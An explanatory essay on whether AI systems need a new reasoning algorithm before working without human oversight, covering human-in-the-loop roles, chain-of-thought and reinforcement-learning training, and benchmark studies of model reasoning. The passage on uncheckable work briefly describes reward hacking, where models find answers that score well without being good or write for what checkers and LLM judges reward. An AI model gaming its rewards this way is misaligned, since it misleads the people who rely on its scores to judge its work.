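# Is an algorithmic breakthrough in machine reasoning needed before AI systems can work without a human in the loop?

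## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Companies have also built agents, which are LLMs connected to web browsers, code editors and other tools so that they can take a series of actions towards a goal.

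People still check much of what these systems produce. A common expectation is that the models will go on getting better at storing and finding information, but that people will have to keep checking them until somebody invents an algorithm that lets a machine reason its way through a problem. That expectation contains four claims:

1. Memory and recall will keep improving.
2. People stay in the loop because models cannot reason through problems.
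3. Only a new algorithm will change that.
4. The new algorithm is some way off.

The argument depends little on the forecast about memory. Even if that forecast is wrong, people might still be checking AI systems' work because the systems don't reason well enough. This causal claim about why people stay in the loop could itself be wrong, because models may already reason well enough for the job or people may be there for some other reason. The claim that a new algorithm is needed is wrong if more training and better engineering of existing methods are enough, and in that case it no longer matters when the algorithm arrives.

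### Who holds this view

Different people have argued for different parts of this expectation, at different times and about different models. In a November 2024 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, *AI’s Not to Reason Why (Because We Don’t Know If It Can)*, Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin wrote that AI may speed up thinking but "is not ready to replace our thinking". All three work for the US Army, and they recommended pairing soldiers with the software over delegating decisions to it. They wrote shortly after OpenAI released its first model built to break a problem into steps before answering, so their verdict predates most of what such models have done.

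Peiyang Song, a Caltech student who co-wrote a February 2026 review of LLM reasoning failures, told Live Science in *'Not how you build a digital mind'* that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". Scaling here means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. People often cite Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, for a timescale. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called agents "cognitively lacking" and said fixing them would take "about a decade".

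These statements agree less than they seem to. Karpathy's figure of a decade covers several shortcomings, including clumsy computer use and the inability to retain what a user has told the model, so it is not an estimate of when a reasoning algorithm will arrive. He also described it as an intuition from about fifteen years in the field. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that "one or two more big breakthroughs" may be necessary. He listed better memory alongside long-term reasoning and planning, so he does not treat memory as the easy part.

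Hassabis and Song were also talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability in every area. That is far harder to achieve than doing one job without supervision, so evidence that AGI needs a breakthrough does not show that an unattended bookkeeping agent needs one.

The computer scientist Peter Denning is more pessimistic. SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence* describes his argument that much human skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into symbols that a machine could process. If he is right, even hoping for an algorithmic breakthrough is too optimistic.

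### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | text so far, weights)

The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. The software picks a token according to the calculated probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this makes such a system harder to test and rely on.

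The formula also shows that a model can draw information from two places. One is its weights, which store what it learned in training. The other is the text so far, which includes the instructions, any documents the user supplies, the conversation and the model's own output, all of which must fit in the context window. Karpathy compares what is in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. He says a model answering a question about a book from its weights will often be roughly right, but will do much better with the chapter in its context window.

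Patel gave rough figures for the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the version with 70 billion weights can store only about 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in its context window, the same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, or about 35 million times as much. Storage size is only a loose measure of what a model can use, but the gap is so wide that the point holds even if the measure is quite inaccurate.

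Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. A user's correction stays in the context window, where it can affect the rest of the session, but it is lost in the next session unless the surrounding software saves it and adds it to the new context.

### Recall, memory and reasoning

Recall is retrieving a fact or method from the model's weights or input. Memory is keeping information from one step or session for use in a later one. Reasoning is reaching a sound conclusion through linked intermediate steps.

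A tax example shows the difference. The answer to "What is the top rate of income tax?" is listed in a table, and a model that finds it has recalled it. Suppose instead that an invented country taxes the first 10,000 of income at 0%, the next 30,000 at 20% and everything above that at 40%. The tax-free allowance shrinks by 1 for every 2 of income above 50,000. A woman earns a salary of 44,000 and another 12,000 from freelance work, and she spent 4,000 on that work. How much income tax does she owe?

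No table lists the answer. Her income is 52,000, so her allowance falls by 1,000 to 9,000. She pays 6,000 on the next 30,000 and 5,200 on the remaining 13,000, for a total of 11,200. If the model leaves out her expenses at the start, it will get 13,600 even if it does every later step correctly.

The system uses memory if she mentioned the expenses in a session last month and it applies them now without her repeating them. It also uses memory within the calculation, since it has to carry the reduced allowance from one step to the next. The rates come from recall. A model that reasons well from bad premises will still be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a valid syllogism whose first premise is false: all birds can fly, penguins are birds, therefore penguins can fly.

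So the abilities depend on each other, and a forecast that memory will improve quickly while reasoning does not depends on separating abilities that most real tasks combine. Karpathy would like to separate them inside the model. He thinks that training gives a model both a store of knowledge and a set of problem-solving procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core", and that the knowledge may even be making the procedures less effective.

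Some complaints about AI models concern both reasoning and continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new training run by the developer. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports the view of Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, that a model has no good mechanism for updating its knowledge after a failure. He wants models that can work through a difficulty and get unstuck, which sounds like reasoning but is partly continual learning.

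The definition of reasoning is deliberately practical, because somebody deciding whether to check a tax return an AI prepared mostly needs to know whether the steps are valid and the total is right. That need is the same even if AI does not reason as humans do, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

Reasoning also covers many different skills. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says that medicine has about 183 specialties and that the reasoning differs a little in each. A model could be good enough for one specialty and very bad in another.

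### What would count as a breakthrough

An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method of training or computation that produces an ability existing methods would not, even with more data, computing power or engineering. Karpathy's example of a "seismic shift" is AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success led the whole field to start training neural networks. He has lived through two or three such shifts and expects more, because they come "with almost surprising regularity".

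The last clause of the definition is hard to apply, because nobody can rerun history to see what more computing power alone would have done. People who call for a breakthrough also tend to be vague about what would qualify. Song's list of what human-level reasoning may require includes "architectural innovations", which would qualify if they brought a new ability, and "improved robustness training", which may be more of what developers already do. Hassabis counts more efficient context windows, which could come from either kind of work. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* asks for "algorithmic cleverness" because energy and data are limited, but a cleverer way to get the same ability for less money would not qualify.

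A vague definition of "breakthrough" can make the claim impossible to refute. If people call any method that works a breakthrough after the fact, the claim is true by definition. Under the strict definition, the claim could be false, for instance if longer training with existing methods proves sufficient.

### The person in the loop

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study, defines a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". For an AI system at work, this usually means a person who must approve or correct an output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, but does not approve each action. When people are out of the loop, the system acts without anyone monitoring it.

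Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. A clerk who releases each payment is in the loop. If the agent pays on its own while the clerk watches and can stop it, the clerk is on the loop. If the clerk goes home and the payments continue, the clerk is out of the loop. Even then, people chose the software and set its spending limit. Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading partly because it leaves out most of the ways people shape such a system.

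One finer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), describes five roles for the user, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The word "approver" can mislead. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the scale, the approver has to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, which is much less work than releasing every invoice.

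Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. In their example, a user requests an account of generative AI's economic impact in the United States, and only the user's role varies, while the model, tools and request stay the same. As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms; as a consultant, the user comments on a plan the agent has drawn up. If they are right, a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy, or let a modest one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. An older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* also covers, instead ties higher autonomy to progress towards AGI. The claim that people stay in the loop because models cannot reason depends on something like this second view.

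What is the person there to do? Five jobs cover most cases: catching errors, supplying missing context, setting goals, authorising actions and bearing responsibility.

Better machine reasoning would most directly affect the human's job of catching errors. Crootof and colleagues recount the case of MIDAS, software with which Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fully automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not an exact measure of the reviewers' skill, and 44% is still a high error rate. Even so, the reviewers would have had less to do if the software had made fewer mistakes.

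Better reasoning only partly makes up for missing context. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates a treatment's risk assuming that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. A program that reasoned better might notice the assumption and ask about it, but it could not deduce the patient's religion from data that do not contain it. Similarly, the agent in Feng and colleagues' research example has to request sign-in credentials because it cannot deduce them.

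Goals depend on what somebody wants. A model can identify conflicts between two aims, and a better model will do so more often, but the choice between them belongs to whoever has to live with the result. Authorising an action depends on who has the right to spend the money or sign the contract, and better reasoning doesn't give a model that right. Sometimes a human is put in the loop to cause delay. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to slow down high-frequency trading.

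Of the roles a human can have in the loop, bearing responsibility depends least on how well the machine reasons. After the USS McCain collided with another ship, an investigation of its touch-screen steering showed that neither of two helmsmen had realised which station was steering. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, while the people who developed and deployed the system faced no known consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this "scapegoating" and argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. Even if the practice is unjust, a more intelligent steering system would not have given the Navy anyone else to charge.

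### Necessary is not the same as sufficient

A breakthrough is necessary if AI systems cannot work without human involvement until one occurs. If an AI system can already do a task acceptably, unattended and with existing methods, that task does not require a breakthrough. Much depends on what counts as acceptable. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) notes that keeping a human in the loop assumes people decide better than the machine, which is not always true. If a clerk misjudges five invoices in a hundred and the software misjudges four, accuracy is no reason to wait for a new algorithm. A breakthrough could therefore be necessary for some tasks, such as negotiating a merger, but not for others, such as sorting the post.

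The claim that a breakthrough is sufficient means that people could step back once it arrived. That claim can be false even if a breakthrough is necessary. TechTarget describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 models outperformed physicians on six clinical reasoning tasks. The experts it interviewed still agreed that the goal should not be to replace people in healthcare. Six tasks are a small part of medicine, and several of those experts are doctors with an interest in keeping their jobs. But David Liebovitz of Northwestern University gave a reason that does not depend on the models' scores: "reasoning alone isn't the whole job of a doctor".

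*From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article on commanders who use AI, cites John Zerilli and colleagues' point that problems of control can worsen as the technology improves, because a system can become too fast and complex for its operator to control effectively. If an army still wanted a person to answer for each decision, that person would then be less able to judge it.

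## How did language models learn to work through problems step by step?

The first method needed no new training. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed LLMs a few worked examples with the steps written out before asking them a question. The same year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the question instead. Both approaches led the model to write out its own intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and it did much better on complex problems, as Guo, Yang and colleagues recount in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

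Developers also trained models on worked solutions that people had written. Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek argued that people can write only so many solutions, and that a model imitating those solutions is unlikely to find a better method.

OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The resulting model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, without being prompted to. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and published its training method, which many researchers outside the large companies have since built on.

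### Why writing the steps down helps

A model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token it writes, however hard the question is. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token, which comes to roughly 74 billion additions and multiplications. If its first token has to be the answer, that is all the computing it can do between the end of the question and the answer. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can do about a thousand times as much.

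The written steps also store results. In the tax example from the previous section, once the model has written that the woman's income is 52,000, it can use that number in generating every later token. Without it, the model would have to work out her income, her reduced allowance and the tax in each band all at once. The steps store mistakes too, such as an income figure that leaves out her expenses.

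More steps are not always better. Guo and colleagues found that R1 sometimes wrote far more than a simple question needed.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The training method behind R1 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means that a program can check the answers. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a question. DeepSeek used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per round.
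2. A program checks each attempt. In maths it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek added a smaller requirement, a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.
3. The training software compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

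4. The software adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two further terms keep the changes small. One limits the credit for shifting an attempt's probability in a single round, and the other penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

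DeepSeek calls this rule group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older method, PPO, usually needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate how well an attempt is likely to do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

DeepSeek first applied the method to its base model, which had learned only to predict text, with no separate training on worked solutions. In 10,400 rounds of training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not reward length. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, training on writing and other general tasks, and a second stage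 of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would prefer.

Developers of the leading commercial models disclose much less. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes the general pattern in 2026. Models still get most of their knowledge from predicting text, mostly written by people. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning, increasingly in practice environments where a program checks the result. Transformer credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

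### Do models have sudden insights?

Partway through training, R1-Zero began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one example, it stopped in the middle of solving an equation, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and began to re-examine its steps. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on more than a million chains of thought, most of them from small Qwen and Llama models that they had trained with GRPO. They used GPT-4o to flag every chain in which the model dropped one approach for another. It flagged about 6% of them. On maths problems, their smallest model was right 14% of the time when it switched and 33% of the time when it didn't. Some of that gap is there because hard problems cause more switching, but when the researchers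 compared attempts at the same problem, switching still went with a drop of about 8 percentage points.

Instructing the model to rethink its answers did help. Its accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% on the first run to 40.6% on the second, which corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right ones wrong. Larger models may benefit more from reconsidering, and the method misses any change of approach that the model doesn't put into words. But the phrase "wait, let me re-evaluate" in a chain of thought isn't reliable evidence that the model has caught its own mistake.

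### Did the training create the ability?

R1-Zero improved enormously, but it may have been getting better at producing solutions that the base model could already produce now and then. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.98^256). If training raises its success rate to 80%, pass@1 (the chance of success in one try) goes up fortyfold, but pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 tries) barely changes. So pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what it can do at all.

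Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on open models with up to 32 billion weights. With one try, the models trained with RLVR beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

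Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at 25 very hard school maths questions and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain much of its success. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding answers it could already find, but leaves it unable to find some others that it could find before. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

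They left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it does, and that a model trained for longer can solve some problems that the base model fails even after very many attempts. A review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes ProRL's results as mixed, with performance continuing to improve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelling off on others.

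*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how both sides could be right. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 is already so close to 100% that more practice on that problem can't raise it. But more practice makes the model's answers more alike, so it can lose rare solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell.

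They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO's formula would give those attempts an advantage of zero, so they penalised every wrong attempt instead, which pushes the model away from approaches that don't work. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their finished method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems out of 30. They tested only models with about 7 billion weights, using one set of training problems.

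Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past the all-failed problem with outside help. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, then ran GRPO as usual. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. This is good evidence that the limit can move, but part of the gain came from the worked solutions.

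It is hard to prove that a base model couldn't have solved a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reduced the uncertainty by building a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had learned from. They taught it a game of rewriting strings of letters one rule at a time, where one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a". Then they gave it problems too long to solve one rule at a time within its token limit, and rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter.

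The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. It had found shortcuts that combine rules, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and had learned to reuse them. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could confirm that the shortcuts were valid. A second model, which learned by copying its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then stalled. It copied everything in those attempts, including invalid moves. GRPO also compares successes with failures, so moves that appear mostly in failures become less likely.

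A letter game is very different from accountancy, but Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result from training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary LLM, to simplify logic circuits. In both cases, the base model already had the component skills, and training taught it to combine them.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a base model can write almost all of a good solution but choose badly at a few points that matter. The base model solved 10.0% of AIME problems on a single try, and a trained version solved 19.3%. The base model then wrote the answers again, but wherever the two models' first choices of token differed, the trained model's choice replaced its own. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained one did, closed about a third of the gap. Neither inserting "Wait" by fixed rules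 nor making the base model favour its own most probable answers reproduced the benefit of the later choices.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that better choices at each step can add up to what looks like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts, and even with 256 tries it has only about a 3% chance of solving the problem. If its accuracy per step rises to 98%, it succeeds 45% of the time on the first try, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

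Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which training expands ability only if the base model could not solve the problem in any number of attempts. That standard is nearly impossible to meet because an LLM gives every token some probability, so any answer would eventually turn up unless the software excludes unlikely tokens. Under a practical limit such as 1,024 tries, the 2026 experiments show that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, at least in small models that already have the necessary skills. It works less well when those skills are missing. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which training mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, while weak planning limited them on more novel ones.

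### Was this the breakthrough?

DeepSeek's result looks like a breakthrough even under the strict definition. The company started with a model that failed most AIME problems and trained it, without showing it any human-written solutions, until it solved most of them. Guo and colleagues report that the trained model also beat comparable models that had learned from human demonstrations.

One argument against calling this an algorithmic breakthrough is that the method was not new. Researchers published PPO in 2017, and GRPO is a variation on it that needs less computing power. Another is that much of the ability came from the base model. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3's training data contained a lot of maths and code, along with some web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model had already seen plenty of step-by-step reasoning. They say that pretrained models have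 substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls this eliciting a capability rather than creating one.

For unattended work, how often a model is right on its first try matters more than whether training gave it new abilities. A model that gets an invoice right once in 50 attempts has about a 99% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), but somebody has to find the right attempt. Training that raises its first-try success rate to four in five leaves that person much less to do, even if it creates no new ability.

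Whether or not reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) counts as a breakthrough, its history doesn't fit well with the idea that people must wait for an algorithm that lets machines reason. If RLVR was the breakthrough, it arrived by 2024, and people are still checking the work. If it wasn't, developers have made a lot of progress by extending existing methods. Someone who argues that a further breakthrough is needed would have to point to something RLVR cannot do, and the most obvious candidate is work that no program can check.

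### Work that no program can check

Developers can train a model on millions of tax calculations because a program can check each one against the right answer, but a program can't easily check whether a letter to the tax office is persuasive. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever possible, because a checking program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. The guide says this mostly won't work for open-ended helpfulness.

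The usual alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from examples of preferred answers and then scores new ones. Its scores only approximate what people want, so the model in training can find answers that score well without being good, which developers call reward hacking. Guo and colleagues encountered this problem, so they used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in the final stage of R1's training. They say that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on these tasks is an open problem.

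Even a good check may be too slow to use much in training. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, so R1 improved only modestly at it. A check on the final answer can also reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance. It also rewards presentation, and Chen and colleagues think some of the early gains from RLVR come from models learning to put the answer where the checker looks for it.

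These limits would matter less if practice on checkable problems also improved other work. DeepSeek's results at different stages of R1's training give some idea of how much it does. During the stage that concentrated on reasoning, the AIME score rose from 59% to 74%. On two benchmarks in which another LLM judges open-ended answers, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Those two scores rose much more in the last stage, to 87.6 and 92.3, after DeepSeek had added general tasks and preference rewards. Even these gains may overstate R1's improvement. DeepSeek had trained its reward model on an LLM's judgements, using the prompt format of one of the two benchmarks, so R1 may partly have learned to write answers that LLM judges score highly.

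*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites somewhat more encouraging evidence from Huan and colleagues, whose controlled experiments found that reinforcement learning on maths preserved or improved several non-mathematical abilities more reliably than training on worked solutions did. But merely preserving an ability is a modest result, and the review cautions that the experiments do not show that RLVR produces general reasoning in every setting. Transformer reports that models still struggle in situations with no clearly right move, where it is hard to tell which action deserves the reward.

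## Do today's models reason, or do they recall what they have seen?

A right answer doesn't show how a model reached it. The model may have worked the problem out, or its training data may have included the same problem or one that differed only in its numbers. The checking programs described in the previous section reward all three equally. The difference starts to matter when no person checks the work. A bookkeeping agent that merely recalls how people handle common invoices could do well for weeks and then get an unusual one wrong.

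Psychologists faced this problem long before computers existed. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with the questioner out of sight, Hans failed, because he had been reading people's faces. Melanie Mitchell told this story to Quanta Magazine and compared it to a modern case. An AI system seemed to be good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could also answer them without the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

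Researchers have therefore tried two kinds of experiment. They change a familiar problem in ways that shouldn't make it harder for anyone who can reason, or they set a problem that the model can't have seen.

### Old questions with new numbers

GSM8K is a collection of over 8,000 school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models answered about 95% of its test questions correctly, but they might have trained on those questions because the collection was so popular. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions, which need the same steps as the originals. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but isn't.

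These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google, open) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

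Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the strongest models. Most of the 25 models did somewhat better on the original questions than on the variants, which would be expected if they had seen the originals in training. But the evidence for this is weak, because Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drop is not statistically significant under a test that some other researchers consider more suitable.

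The irrelevant clauses hurt performance much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another question included today's prices and the fact that they were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

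Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were copying steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The kiwi mistake fits that explanation, because a phrase like "but five of them" usually does signal subtraction in a school problem. But a pupil who has learned that exam questions use every number might make the same mistake, and few teachers would conclude that the pupil can't reason. The models are also two years old. Even then, the irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 percentage points and o1-preview's by 19, so the model with more training in reasoning was less affected.

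### Apple's puzzles

GSM-Symbolic mostly changed the surface details of a problem. *The Illusion of Thinking*, another Apple study (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), kept the rules the same and made the problem bigger.

One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The method is the same at every size, so somebody who understands it for three disks should be able to solve ten, given enough patience.

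The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides on a one-row board; Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks; and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without a long chain of thought, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and let Claude and DeepSeek's models write up to 64,000 tokens.

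On easy puzzles, the versions without a long chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning versions while writing less. The reasoning versions often found the right solution early, then went on exploring wrong ones. They did better than the other versions on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

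Two further results seemed to be evidence against the idea that the models reason. The models failed at about the same puzzle size as before even when the question included the solution method, so that they only had to follow it. Claude also almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen fewer examples of River Crossing on the web. If so, Claude's success at the Tower of Hanoi came partly from recall.

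### What the critics found

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper raised three objections, some of which have held up better than others.

The first is that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for only 12 or 13 disks, and Apple had tested puzzles with more. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the sizes above 12. But most models failed by eight disks, where a solution takes about 2,500 tokens, and they typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. Lawsen concedes that the failures came well before the limit, and argues that the models cut their answers short without being forced to. In a separate attempt to repeat the experiment, a model did write that it would stop to avoid making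 the answer too long.

Later experiments suggest that limited output length explains only a small part of the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and found that no answer was cut off, so its token limit was not the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with four disks or more and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

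Lawsen's second objection was correct. With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues now use only smaller versions, and point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs up anyway. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four lets the solver repeat one routine, taking two pairs over and bringing one back, whereas a boat for three leaves few safe moves. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is, and Gemini could carry out almost 200 moves correctly once it had a simple routine.

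The third objection concerns tools. Lawsen asked four models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy, though from few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so writing one doesn't test understanding. They compare this to letting a student use software in an exam on integration.

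They are right about the Tower of Hanoi. Its solution is a standard programming exercise, so Lawsen's test may be better evidence of recall than Apple's was. But the exam comparison doesn't apply to work. Accountants can usually use spreadsheets, and an agent that can run programs doesn't have to write out 32,767 moves one by one.

### Can small slips explain the collapse?

A model can know the right method and still make mistakes carrying it out. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that this happens on long, repetitive tasks. At each step the model has to pick out the few tokens that matter from many similar ones, and it does so slightly inaccurately. The inaccuracies add up over the task, and the model writes a wrong token once they pass a threshold.

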